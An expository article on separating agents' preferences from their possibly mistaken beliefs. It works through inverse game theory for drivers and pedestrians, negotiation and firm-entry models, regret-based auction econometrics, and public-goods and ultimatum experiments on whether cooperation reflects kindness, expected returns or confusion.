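An observer who assumes that agents predict each other correctly can mistake a misunderstanding for a preference. Suppose Carla and Dan both want to hunt stag together but have only just met. Dan expects Carla to hunt stag, so he goes after the stag every day for a week. Carla expects Dan to hunt hares, so she hunts hares all week. An observer who assumes equilibrium supposes that Carla knew Dan was hunting stag, and wrongly concludes that she likes hares at least as much as a joint hunt. The observer also supposes that Dan knew he would be alone, and wrongly concludes that he likes a failed stag hunt at least as much as a hare.

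An observer who drops the equilibrium assumption no longer knows what each agent expected, and has to assume something else. Most methods below estimate the agents' beliefs along with their preferences. The last one ignores beliefs and assumes only that agents learn reasonably well from experience.

### Drivers who misjudge each other

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, start from the fact that most inverse game theory treats agents' objectives as unknown to the observer but known to the agents. They call this level-1 inference. In their level-2 inference, the observer also estimates what each agent thinks the others want. (These levels describe the observer's task, and are different from a player's level in level-k reasoning.)

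With two drivers, A and B, the observer estimates four things: A's objective, B's objective, A's estimate of B's objective and B's estimate of A's. The model assumes that A computes a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by her own objective and her estimate of B's, then drives her part of it. B does the same with his own objective and his estimate of hers. If either estimate is wrong, A and B are solving different games, and their combined driving may not be an equilibrium of either one. The observer looks for the four values that make the observed movements most probable. With N agents there are N² values to estimate, compared with N in level-1 inference.

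Khan and colleagues' main example is a lane change. Two cars are side by side on a two-lane road, and one driver wants to move into the other's lane. Each driver misjudges which lane the other wants, so both drive too cautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes the drivers understand each other might conclude that both want to stay where they are.

Khan and colleagues simulated two drivers aiming for the centre of the same lane, 1 metre from the edge of the road. They ran 64 versions, varying each driver's estimate of the other's target between 0.5 and 4 metres. When both estimates were right, the lane change went smoothly. With small errors, the cars usually managed the change, sometimes after a temporary deadlock or with an aggressive manoeuvre. Larger errors often caused a deadlock.

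Khan and colleagues then applied both kinds of inference to a run in which the cars were stuck at first. The observer saw the cars' positions ten times a second, with errors of around 10 centimetres, and kept updating its estimates of the drivers' target from the latest 1.5 seconds of data. Both methods started with a guess of 2 metres, the middle of the road, and stayed near it at first, but by the end both had found the correct target of 1 metre. However, the simpler method could not explain why the cars had been stuck.

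Level-2 inference did produce an explanation for the deadlock, but it was wrong at first. The inferred cause was that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. When the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of its driver's belief quickly became correct. The estimate of the first driver's belief moved toward the true value but never reached it, because once the cars had separated, her belief about the other driver no longer affected how she drove, so her driving provided no more evidence about it.

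The false explanation is a risk of the problem itself. The method measures how badly a set of estimates fits, then adjusts the estimates step by step to reduce this misfit. The misfit can have several low points, so the search may stop at the wrong one. If the misfit were shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, the misfit halfway between two guesses would never be more than the average of their misfits. Khan and colleagues construct a simple game where two guesses have misfits of 0.06 and 0.60, which average 0.33, but the guess halfway between them has a misfit of 0.40, so the misfit in this game is not bowl-shaped.

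They also prove that when agents have different ideas of the game, level-1 inference can have an error that no choice of objectives removes. But a better fit for level-2 inference is weak evidence that the agents misjudged each other. Level-1 inference is the special case of level-2 in which everybody's estimates agree, so the extra values in level-2 cannot make the fit to the same data worse. The observer should check whether level-2 inference also fits new data better.

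The method assumes that each driver plays an equilibrium of the game she imagines and thinks everyone else imagines the same game. The drivers' actions together need not form an equilibrium. The method therefore allows for a driver who misjudges the other, but not for one who suspects that the other has misjudged her. The observer also needs a formula for the drivers' objectives. In the lane-change simulations, the observer knew how much weight the drivers gave to lane position, speed and effort, and had to infer only their target lanes. An observer who got these weights wrong might conclude that a driver had misjudged the other when she was only timid.

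### Where was the pedestrian going?

A similar problem arises even if agents make no predictions about each other. In *Pedestrian Dynamics Inference Using Control Barrier Functions and Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming*, Grover, Lyu and colleagues try to work out where people are heading from how they walk. A walker's path reflects both her goal and the adjustments she makes to avoid walls and other people, and the observer doesn't know how large those adjustments are.

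Their model gives each walker a preferred velocity. At every moment she takes the velocity closest to it that satisfies a safety rule. When she walks straight towards somebody at distance d, the rule limits her speed v by

d × v ≤ γ(d² − D²),

where D is the smallest distance she accepts and γ measures how boldly she approaches it. Suppose she would like to walk at 1.5 metres per second, with D = 1 and γ = 0.5. When somebody is standing 2 metres ahead, she must satisfy 2v ≤ 1.5, so she slows to 0.75 metres per second. A bolder person whose preferred speed is 0.75 would walk at exactly the same speed. The observer can distinguish the two by watching them with more space. At 5 metres the limit for the cautious walker is 2.4 metres per second, so she walks at her preferred 1.5.

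An observer learns about a walker's caution only from moments when somebody is in her way, and about her goal from moments when nobody is. Part of the task is to tell these moments apart. Grover and colleagues' algorithms do this by classifying each obstacle, at each moment, as affecting the walker or not.

The first test used a simulated walker among 14 walls and obstacles, with no other people. Given exact measurements, the algorithms recovered the preferred velocity perfectly and D to within about 2.4 centimetres on average. The estimates of γ were off by about 50, a huge error compared with the 0.5 in the example above. Yet the paths reconstructed from these estimates were on average only about a millimetre from the true ones, so the walker's movements evidently contained almost no information about γ.

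The simulation shows that a reconstructed path can be right when a parameter is badly wrong, which makes the results for real people harder to interpret. Grover and colleagues selected 15 scenes in which most people walked at a nearly constant velocity, and the reconstructed paths mostly lay close to the real ones. They conclude that the estimated parameters explain how the people moved, but nobody knows the true parameters of real people, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

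The data can expose some bad assumptions about a person's goal. For example, the model assumed a constant preferred velocity, so it poorly reproduced the path of a pedestrian who turned abruptly. In place of equilibrium, the model assumes that people react to where others are now rather than where they expect them to go. This assumption is harder to test because if a woman steps aside early, foreseeing a crowd at the door, the model can account for it only by changing its estimate of her goal or her caution.

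### Generosity and fear of refusal

Negotiators often offer more than the other side would have required. They may be generous, or they may wrongly think a smaller offer would be rejected. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, built a model to distinguish these explanations.

They used a board game in which players need coloured chips to move towards a goal. A proposer offers to exchange chips with a responder, who may also have an offer from a third player and can accept only one offer. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points, each unused chip is worth 10, and a player who falls short loses 25 for every remaining square. In one example, the proposer asks for a blue chip that would take her to the goal, and offers a chip that would move the responder one square closer. The exchange would raise her score by 115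 points and the responder's by 15.

The model describes the proposer's preferences by two weights, one on her own gain and one on the responder's gain. Two more weights describe what she thinks the responder cares about, and a fifth number describes how attractive she thinks the unknown outside offer is. She values each possible offer at its utility to her times her estimate of the probability that the responder will accept it, and chooses among the offers by the softmax rule.

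Ficici and Pfeffer prove that different values of these parameters always lead to different behaviour somewhere. Their simplified case has a single feature x, such as the size of a benefit that both players value. The proposer's expected utility is then

wx / (1 + (1 + e^z) e^(−vx)),

where w is how much she cares about x, v is how much she thinks the responder does, and z describes the outside offer. When x is very large, she is sure that the responder will accept. The denominator is then close to 1, and her expected utility rises in a straight line with slope w. That reveals her preference. How far her expected utility falls below this line at smaller values of x reveals v and z, which are her beliefs.

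In the full model, the same reasoning lets an observer distinguish generosity from fear of refusal. A proposer who fears refusal has no reason to improve an offer she is sure the responder will accept, but a generous one may improve it anyway. To tell them apart, the observer needs to see choices among offers that are almost certain to be accepted. The proof assumes that every possible offer can come up, but a real board allows only about 40 to 400 offers.

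Ficici and Pfeffer collected 536 offers from 69 people, who played each round with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner. They compared several models, each with a different assumption about the proposers' beliefs. To model proposers with correct beliefs, they estimated responders' behavior from the responders' own decisions. The error below measures how improbable people's offers were under each model, using only offers the model had not been fitted to.

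| Assumption about proposers | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| They choose at random | 5.011 |
| They think responders have the same preferences as they do | 4.499 |
| They have no beliefs about responders | 4.422 |
| They have correct beliefs | 4.087 |
| They share the same beliefs, which may be wrong | 4.080 |
| They may have different beliefs, which may be wrong | 4.070 |

The clearest result is that these proposers did not expect responders to be like themselves. A model that assumed they did fit the offers worse than one that left out beliefs, while the model with correct beliefs made the actual offers about 50 per cent more probable. The evidence that proposers were mistaken is much weaker. Allowing false beliefs made the actual offers only about 2 per cent more probable than assuming correct ones, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

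Ficici and Pfeffer reasonably describe the proposers' beliefs as slightly incorrect, though the beliefs may have been correct. Some of the estimated beliefs look far from the truth, but this has little effect on the fit. The responders fell into two types, which made up about 67 and 33 per cent of them. In a typical estimate, one group of proposers thought the types were almost equally common, and another thought 97 per cent of responders were of the first type.

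The method does not require equilibrium, but it relies on the formula for how a proposer combines preferences and beliefs. Comparing versions of the formula on data, as in the table, does not test them against explanations that none of them includes. Ficici and Pfeffer point out that a proposer may make a generous offer because she dislikes the risk of refusal, even when she estimates that risk correctly. In their model, such an offer could only be explained by her generosity or her beliefs.

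### A variable that matters only to the rival

Economists can separate beliefs from preferences with less reliance on an exact formula by using a variable that affects a rival's payoff but has no direct effect on the agent's own. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) gives examples such as the prices a rival pays for its supplies and whether the rival is already in the market. If a firm changes its behaviour when such a variable changes, it must be because the firm expects the rival to behave differently.

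Suppose Omar and Nora each decide, in many similar towns, whether to open a bakery. They decide at the same time. Omar's profit depends on whether Nora opens, but it makes no difference to him what rent she pays. Let B be the probability Omar gives to Nora opening at a particular rent. Let π₁ be his profit from opening if she opens too, and π₀ his profit if she doesn't. If he stays out he gets 0. Opening is then worth

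q = π₀ + B(π₁ − π₀)

to him on average. Under the softmax rule with noise of 1, the observer can calculate q from how often Omar opens.

| Nora's rent | Nora opens | Omar opens | Omar's q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 80% | 23% | −1.2 |
| **Medium** | 50% | 31% | −0.8 |
| **High** | 20% | 77% | 1.2 |

Without knowing Omar's profits, the observer can now test whether he predicts Nora correctly. Nora opens 80 per cent of the time at low rent, 50 per cent at medium rent and 20 per cent at high rent, so half of the total fall occurs between low and medium rent. If Omar's beliefs were correct, half of the total rise in q would occur there too. Instead, q rises by 0.4 out of 2.4, or one sixth. Omar's profits multiply both of these changes in q by the same amount, so they cannot explain the discrepancy, and he must be wrong about Nora at one or more of the three rents.

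To find his profits and beliefs, the observer needs a further assumption. Suppose Omar is right about Nora when her rent is very low or very high, perhaps because those cases are easy to guess. Then

−1.2 = π₀ + 0.8(π₁ − π₀) and 1.2 = π₀ + 0.2(π₁ − π₀),

which gives π₀ = 2 and π₁ = −2. At medium rent, q = −0.8 then implies that B is 0.7. Omar thinks Nora opens in 70 per cent of those towns, when she really opens in 50 per cent.

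The economists Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan proved that this approach also works in dynamic games, where a decision affects profits for years. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (2012), a short review of an early version of their work, describes the procedure. The researcher assumes that a firm's beliefs are correct at two values of the variable that affects only its rival. If the game has a final period, the researcher first estimates the firm's profits and beliefs in that period, when there are no future profits to consider, and then works backwards.

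Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their results to the number of stores that McDonald's and Burger King opened in the United Kingdom. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, they found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they instead assumed that its beliefs were unbiased, they substantially underestimated how much competition affected profits.

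Omar's case shows how this underestimate can happen. Suppose his profits are still 2 and −2, but he underrates the effect of rent on Nora. He thinks she opens 65, 50 and 35 per cent of the time when the true figures are 80, 50 and 20. His q is then −0.6, 0 and 0.6. An observer who assumes that his beliefs are correct will calculate his profits as 1 and −1. Omar reacts weakly because he expects rent to change Nora's behaviour only a little, but the observer concludes that her presence matters half as much to him as it really does.

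The test for correct beliefs would not detect this mistake. Exactly half of the rise in Omar's q occurs between low and medium rent, as it would if he were right. The test detects errors that distort the pattern of his beliefs across the three rents, but not an error that shrinks all the differences between those beliefs in the same proportion. These data also cannot show whether his beliefs are correct at the two rents where the observer assumes they are.

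The chosen variable may also be unsuitable. Nora's rent may be high because her site is in a fashionable town, where Omar would also have more customers. His behaviour would then change with her rent even if he never thought about her. A researcher can look for a better variable, but needs to know something about the business to judge whether it is suitable.

A model can allow for false beliefs without allowing for learning. In the early version of Aguirregabiria and Magesan's model, a firm's belief about what its rival will do in a given year stays the same as that year approaches. Aguirregabiria's more general framework lets firms revise their beliefs, but it assumes that a firm's private information in one period is unrelated to its private information in the next. Rivals therefore can't gradually learn from a firm's decisions that it has, for example, unusually low costs. This limitation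 matters because, as Aguirregabiria notes, biased beliefs are most likely in new markets and after changes in regulation, when firms have the most to learn.

### Agents with little to regret

When agents are still learning, their beliefs may change every day. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) avoids tracking those beliefs by assuming that each agent has small *regret*. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done, on average, by taking the single best action every time, given what the others actually did. Many learning rules achieve small regret in the long run, so the observer doesn't need to know which one an agent uses. If no agent ever changes its action, each has zero regret exactly when it is playing a best response, so a stable outcome in which no agent has regret is a Nash equilibrium.

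Formally, the agent's average payoff must be at least the average payoff it would have got by repeating any single action throughout, minus an allowance ε. Suppose we watch Carla and Dan for 20 days and want to know u, the value Carla puts on a joint stag hunt. As before, her payoff is −1.2 for hunting stag alone and 0 for hunting hares. She hunts stag on ten days, and Dan joins her on six of them. She hunts hares on the other ten, and Dan hunts stag on three of those.

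| What Carla might have done | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| **What she did** | 6u − 4.8 |
| **Hares every day** | 0 |
| **Stag every day** | 9u − 13.2 |

If Carla has no regret about not hunting hares every day, then 6u − 4.8 ≥ 0, so u is at least 0.8. If she has no regret about not hunting stag every day, then 6u − 4.8 ≥ 9u − 13.2, so u is at most 2.8. This gives the observer a range for Carla's preference without needing to know what she expected Dan to do on any of the 20 days. Allowing her an average regret of 0.1 a day widens the range to between about 0.47 and 3.47.

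The data can also contradict the assumption. Suppose Dan had hunted stag on three of Carla's stag days and six of her hare days. Zero regret would then require u to be at least 2.8 and at most 0.8, which is impossible. The smallest average regret that any value of u allows is 0.2 a day, when u is about 1.47. The observer can always make the data fit by allowing more regret, but this widens the range of possible preferences. The data can rule out a particular limit on regret, but the observer has to decide how much regret is too much for a competent learner.

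Nekipelov and colleagues developed the method for auctions in which advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay when somebody clicks. Let v be the value of a click to an advertiser. For every fixed bid b, the assumption requires

v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε,

where ΔP(b) is how much the chance of a click would have changed if the advertiser had always bid b, and ΔC(b) is how much the average cost would have changed. Bids that would have brought fewer clicks give a lower limit for v, and bids that would have brought more give an upper limit.

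With more auctions, the observer can calculate this range more accurately, but the range does not necessarily get narrower. Nekipelov and colleagues show that the error shrinks almost as fast as in an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. Their error bound is larger by a factor that grows like the cube root of log N, where N is the number of auctions. For a million auctions, that factor is about 2.4.

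Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, choosing accounts that changed their bids often and so probably used software. For each advertisement, they picked the value of a click that gave the smallest regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, bids averaged about 60 per cent of this value. About 30 per cent of the advertisers had almost no regret. For the rest, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent, which the researchers take as a sign that the software was still learning.

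The method assumes that the value of a click stays fixed, so high regret may also mean that the value changed during the week. Nobody outside the companies knows what a click was worth to them, so the Bing data can't show whether the estimates are right.

Experimenters can check this by telling players what winning is worth to them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies the method to people bidding in such auctions. It calculates a bidder's regret for every possible value from 1 to 60 and selects the value with the least regret. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) uses data from the same auctions and from simple two-player games. It replaces the assumption that people minimise regret with a noisy version, much as quantal response equilibrium replaces best responses with noisy ones. The noisy version consistently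 estimated people's true values more precisely than the minimum-regret method or methods based on Nash equilibrium. So a weaker assumption than equilibrium can give better estimates, but allowing for people's mistakes helps.

Regret can mislead an observer when agents influence each other, because it is calculated with everybody else's behaviour held fixed. It compares how Carla did with how she would have done by hunting hares while Dan did exactly what he did. But she may have hunted stag alone to persuade him to join her later. If the observer's record ends after three lone hunts, she has lost 3.6 and would have lost nothing by hunting hares. Her regret is 1.2 a day whatever u is, because no joint hunt has taken place. The observer learns nothing about how much she wants a joint hunt, and may take her for a poor learner when she is patiently teaching Dan.

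## Do cooperative people care about others, expect a return or misunderstand the game?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs and tell the players exactly what they are. People still often choose actions that earn them less money than they could get, and researchers disagree about why. The players may care about each other, expect to benefit later from their generosity, or have misunderstood the game.

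Most of this argument concerns the *public-goods game*. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter used in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2010), four people each receive 20 tokens, which are worth money. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. Someone who contributes g tokens therefore earns

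20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

If everybody contributes either all 20 tokens or none, the earnings are:

| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 32 | – |
| **3** | 24 | 44 |
| **2** | 16 | 36 |
| **1** | 8 | 28 |
| **0** | – | 20 |

Contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and earns the other three players 1.2 tokens in total. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each person earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

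People contribute anyway. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of how decisions change with age, cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which people contributed 37.7 per cent of their money on average. Over several rounds, contributions usually start at around half and then fall. The fall, like Carla's switch from stag to hares, has more than one possible explanation. The players may have expected others to contribute and contributed less when they didn't, or they may have learned from their own earnings that contributing doesn't pay.

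### Disappointed cooperators

Fischbacher and Gächter tried to measure what people want separately from what they expect. They gave 140 students in Zurich a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount from 0 to 20 that the other three members of their group might contribute. In each row, the students wrote how much they would contribute. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the table determined the actual contribution, so the students had a reason to fill it in honestly. They did not have to predict what the others would contribute, because each row stated the average. They knew that they would play this game only once, so they could not expect a return.

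About 55 per cent of the students were *conditional cooperators*, who contributed more when the others did. Another 23 per cent wrote zero in every row. For 12 per cent, contributions rose with those of the others up to a point and then fell, and the remaining 10 per cent fitted none of these patterns.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, in which they stated what they expected the others to contribute. Their contributions started at about 8 tokens on average and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round. The tables suggest why. On average, a student's table said to contribute

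0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

If everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat what they did in the last round, contributions go from 8 to 4.4, then to 2.8 and 2.1. Contributions fall even without any selfish players, because everyone wants to contribute somewhat less than the others and so keeps adjusting downwards.

Real contributions fell more slowly, for two reasons. The students only partly updated their expectations after each round, giving a weight of about 0.57 to their previous expectation and 0.42 to what they had just seen. They also contributed more than their tables implied. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players with both habits, the simulated contributions closely followed the real ones. In a simulation of players who exactly matched what they expected from others, contributions barely fell, so growing pessimism alone doesn't explain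 the decline.

Two findings count against the view that the players were only learning what pays. In an experiment published in 1988, the economist James Andreoni restarted the game after contributions had fallen, and people began to cooperate again. Someone who has learned that contributing loses money has no obvious reason to do that. About half of Fischbacher and Gächter's students filled in their tables after the ten rounds, and their tables were no less cooperative than those of the students who filled them in before. Either the students had learned little about the incentives in ten rounds, or they had little to learn.

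It is harder to rule out that some students expected a return. Fischbacher and Gächter formed new groups at random every round and kept everyone anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation. But each session had only 20 or 24 people, and a student could still hope to raise cooperation in the whole room. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest this hope may explain why contributions exceeded those in the tables. It might also explain why 23 per cent of students wrote zero in every row, while only 14 per cent contributed nothing in all ten rounds. Some people who would give nothing in a single game evidently gave something when more rounds would follow. They may have been trying to encourage others to cooperate, or trying out different amounts because they weren't sure which would earn them the most.

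### Contributions that help nobody

Before the game, Fischbacher and Gächter asked participants ten questions about how it worked, and waited until everyone had answered all of them correctly. They concluded that they could "safely assume that the participants understood the game". Other researchers disagree, and think that misunderstanding accounts for much of the apparent kindness.

Andreoni (1995) had already tried to measure how much cooperation came from confusion. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, he paid some players according to how their earnings ranked in the group. These players competed for a fixed total, so they couldn't make the group richer by cooperating, and those who contributed had probably misunderstood the game. He concluded that about half of the people who cooperated in the ordinary game were confused and half were kind. He attributed the decline in cooperation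 to "frustrated attempts at kindness" rather than learning.

In 2013 the Oxford zoologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleague Stuart West hid the game from some of their players. The experiment, which Live Science described, had 236 participants. Some played the usual public-goods game. Others could put money into a "black box" that returned some amount. Their payments followed the rules of the same game, but they did not know that their choices affected anyone else, so neither kindness nor disappointment in other players could explain what they contributed. Yet their contributions started at around 40 to 50 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent, much like those in the usual game. In a third version, Burton-Chellew and West gave players extra information about how contributions benefited the others, and these players contributed less.

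The black-box experiment shows that trial and error is enough to produce the familiar decline in contributions, but people who know the rules may reduce theirs for a different reason. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about the box may put in half her money as a cautious guess, while a fair-minded person may contribute half because she expects the others to do so.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested people who knew the rules. They had 72 participants fill in a table like Fischbacher and Gächter's, with computers as the other three group members. Nobody gained from a contribution, and the computers could not reward it. The participants nevertheless divided into the same types as people in earlier experiments with human partners, and about half were conditional cooperators. Participants later played with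 each other. ZME Science reports that they first had to confirm the statement "I understand I am now playing with real people." Those who had cooperated more with the computers also tended to cooperate more with people.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues also asked players whether the contribution that earns them the most money depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because contributing a token costs a player 0.6 whether the others put in 0 tokens or 60. Many conditional cooperators thought it did. A player who believes this and only wants to make money could fill in the table exactly as a fair-minded person would.

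The answer matters for policy. According to the University of Oxford's *Giving money*, some researchers have proposed that governments publicise others' cooperation in places where many people are fair-minded, and punish non-cooperation in places with many free riders. If the experiments mostly measure misunderstanding, they are a poor guide to where fair-minded people or free riders are common.

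An economics blog post, *Conditional cooperation* (2016), objects that this reasoning is circular because it assumes that people can't understand the instructions for the game but can understand the part about playing with computers. The post adds that the subjects are typically students at top universities and that the instructions are not especially difficult.

This objection isn't decisive, since someone can understand who the other players are and still get the arithmetic wrong. But in everyday life it often makes sense to give about as much as others give, and a person may do the same with computers in the laboratory out of habit. If she acquired the habit because she cares about fairness, we could infer from her contribution to a computer that she isn't attending to who benefits in this game, but little about how much she cares for people elsewhere.

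The early experiments with computers were small and compared their participants with different people in other studies. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, in *The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games*, had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. About 83 per cent contributed to the computers, and the average contribution to computers was 89 per cent of the average contribution to people. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would do. If confusion and habit affect both versions equally, concern for the other players explains only about 11 per cent of contributions to people.

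### What makes contributions fall?

In the usual public-goods game, it is hard to tell whether people react to others' contributions or to their own earnings, because players earn more when their partners contribute more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separately varied whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see their partners' contributions. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see their partners' contributions. More than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

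Earlier work pointed the same way. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compared several rules of behaviour and found that a rule for increasing one's own income explained people's choices best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of contributing were made clearer. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell faster where players had more influence over their own earnings. This is as expected if people learn from their earnings, because they can more easily notice that contributing loses money when their earnings depend less on what others do.

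The dispute resumed in 2024 with the paper *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Players in its two experiments had to answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before they could start. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5 per cent of players in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other then misunderstood the game.

In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that the data support the opposite conclusion. In the second experiment, 74 per cent of players got the question from the 2016 study wrong even after passing the quiz. Players also contributed more to computers when the computers contributed more. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that there was no comparison group with fewer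 questions and less feedback, so nobody can tell whether the quiz reduced confusion.

The figures of 4 and 74 per cent are less contradictory than they look, because a player can calculate the earnings in every example of a quiz without noticing that contributing nothing would have paid best in all of them. Inferring preferences from contributions requires that the player has noticed this. The quiz is therefore weak support for reading contributions as kindness, as are the ten questions in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment.

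*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, also from 2024, reports that people contributed no more when each token paid every group member 0.8 instead of 0.4. In a group of four, the higher return reduces the contributor's loss per token from 0.6 to 0.2 and increases the others' total gain from 1.2 to 2.4. Someone who weighs her own loss against the others' gain would contribute at the lower return only if she cared about their money at least half as much as her own, but at the higher return, caring one twelfth as much would be enough. So the players either weren't making this comparison or had concerns that it leaves out, such as doing their share.

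The researchers doubt that confusion explains their results, because the contributions were not random and only 2.8 per cent of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task. But misunderstanding can be systematic, for example when people wrongly think their best choice depends on what others give. People who misunderstand a game also usually don't know it.

The computer and black-box experiments make it likely that much of the cooperation in these games does not come from concern for the other players. Cooperation recovered after Andreoni's restart, so learning from earnings probably does not fully explain how people play. It is uncertain how much of the cooperation comes from kindness, partly because the public-goods game makes giving money to others complicated.

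### Taking away the power to refuse

The *dictator game* is a simpler version of the ultimatum game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. To separate generosity from fear of refusal, Ficici and Pfeffer used a formula for how proposers choose. An experimenter can also separate them by comparing the two games directly, because a dictator has no refusal to fear.

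Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, did this with a representative sample of the Dutch population. They randomly assigned participants to games and analysed the offers of 377 ultimatum proposers and 260 dictators. Each proposer and dictator divided 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, in one of eight ways. None of these was an equal split, so everybody had to favour one side at least slightly.

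Dictators gave about 437 points on average, and ultimatum proposers offered about 502. So the possibility of refusal added about 65 points, and people would have given the rest without it. The possibility of refusal mattered most for small offers. About 20 per cent of dictators gave 300 points or less, but only 5 per cent of ultimatum proposers did.

Because nobody played both games, the comparison can't show which proposers were generous and which feared rejection. Bellemare and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how different groups would play. According to the model, young, highly educated men without jobs made fair ultimatum offers mainly because they thought the other person might refuse a lower one. Older men with little education made similar offers because they disliked unequal outcomes. This difference matters because most such experiments use students, who may be among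 the more selfish members of the population.

### Asking proposers what they expect

Researchers who estimate preferences from ultimatum offers commonly assume that proposers know how likely each offer is to be accepted. Bellemare and colleagues could check this assumption because they had asked responders in advance which offers they would accept, and asked proposers how many people out of 100 they thought would accept each offer.

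The proposers often misjudged how likely responders were to accept. The table compares actual acceptance rates with the beliefs the model estimated for one reference group of proposers (other groups differed little). It also shows what a proposer would earn on average if each set of probabilities were true.

| Points offered | Really accepted | Average earnings | Estimated belief | Expected earnings |
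|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5% | 53 | 11% | 107 |
| **150** | 16% | 132 | 31% | 264 |
| **300** | 32% | 222 | 42% | 293 |
| **450** | 93% | 513 | 54% | 299 |
| **550** | 92% | 412 | 59% | 265 |

(Acceptance fell again for larger offers, down to 55 per cent for the full 1,000 points, because many responders also refused to take much more than the proposer. The proposers foresaw this pattern, though they had never played before.)

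If proposers knew the true rates, one who cared only about money would offer 450 and avoid offering 300, which would earn her about 290 points less on average. We could not then tell from the rarity of low offers whether proposers mind taking a large share. But if proposers held the beliefs in the table, they would expect to earn only a few points less by offering 300 than by offering 450. In that case, since only about 4 per cent of them offered 300, many must have disliked taking so much.

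The assumption also affects how we interpret the most common offer, 550, which 53 per cent of proposers made. A proposer with correct beliefs expects to give up about 100 points by offering 550 instead of 450, so she must strongly dislike being even slightly ahead. With the beliefs in the table, she expects to give up only about 34, so a weaker dislike could explain the same offer.

In their *Supplement to “Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population”*, Bellemare and colleagues estimated proposers' preferences twice, first using the proposers' stated beliefs and then assuming their beliefs were correct. With stated beliefs, the average proposer disliked being 100 points ahead about as much as losing 130 points, and keeping all 1,000 points about as much as losing 1,500. When beliefs were assumed correct, these losses were about 290 and 800 points. That assumption exaggerated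 how much proposers minded a small advantage and understated how much they minded a large one.

Bellemare and colleagues could test their estimates against the dictators' choices, which they had not used to produce either set. Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse, so the researchers could predict the dictators' choices from preferences alone.

| Points given by dictators | Actual | Predicted, using stated beliefs | Predicted, assuming correct beliefs |
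|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| **150** | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| **300** | 10.8% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| **450** | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| **550** | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
| **700 or more** | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

A researcher who assumed that players' beliefs were correct would have predicted that two thirds of dictators would keep everything, but only about one in fourteen did. Both models explained the whole sample's ultimatum offers about equally well, so comparing their fit did little to reveal the mistake. It became obvious only when the researchers used the estimated preferences to predict behavior in another game.

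Stated beliefs can also be inaccurate. Some proposers estimated how many people would accept an offer, and others estimated how many would refuse it. The estimates of refusals implied higher acceptance rates. In the model, the estimated gap was roughly 30 percentage points for an offer of nothing, but only about 6 for an offer of 450. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the true beliefs lay halfway between those implied by the two questions. They asked about beliefs after the offers so that the questions could not affect the offers, but proposers may have adjusted their answers to justify the offers they had just made.

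People also don't always act on the beliefs they state. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in which players' actions were inconsistent with their stated beliefs up to 40 per cent of the time. But Bellemare and colleagues cite an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter in which players' actions fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs that researchers had inferred from past play. Stated beliefs are useful evidence, but they need a test like the one the dictators provided.

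### Shallow reasoning or shallow opponents?

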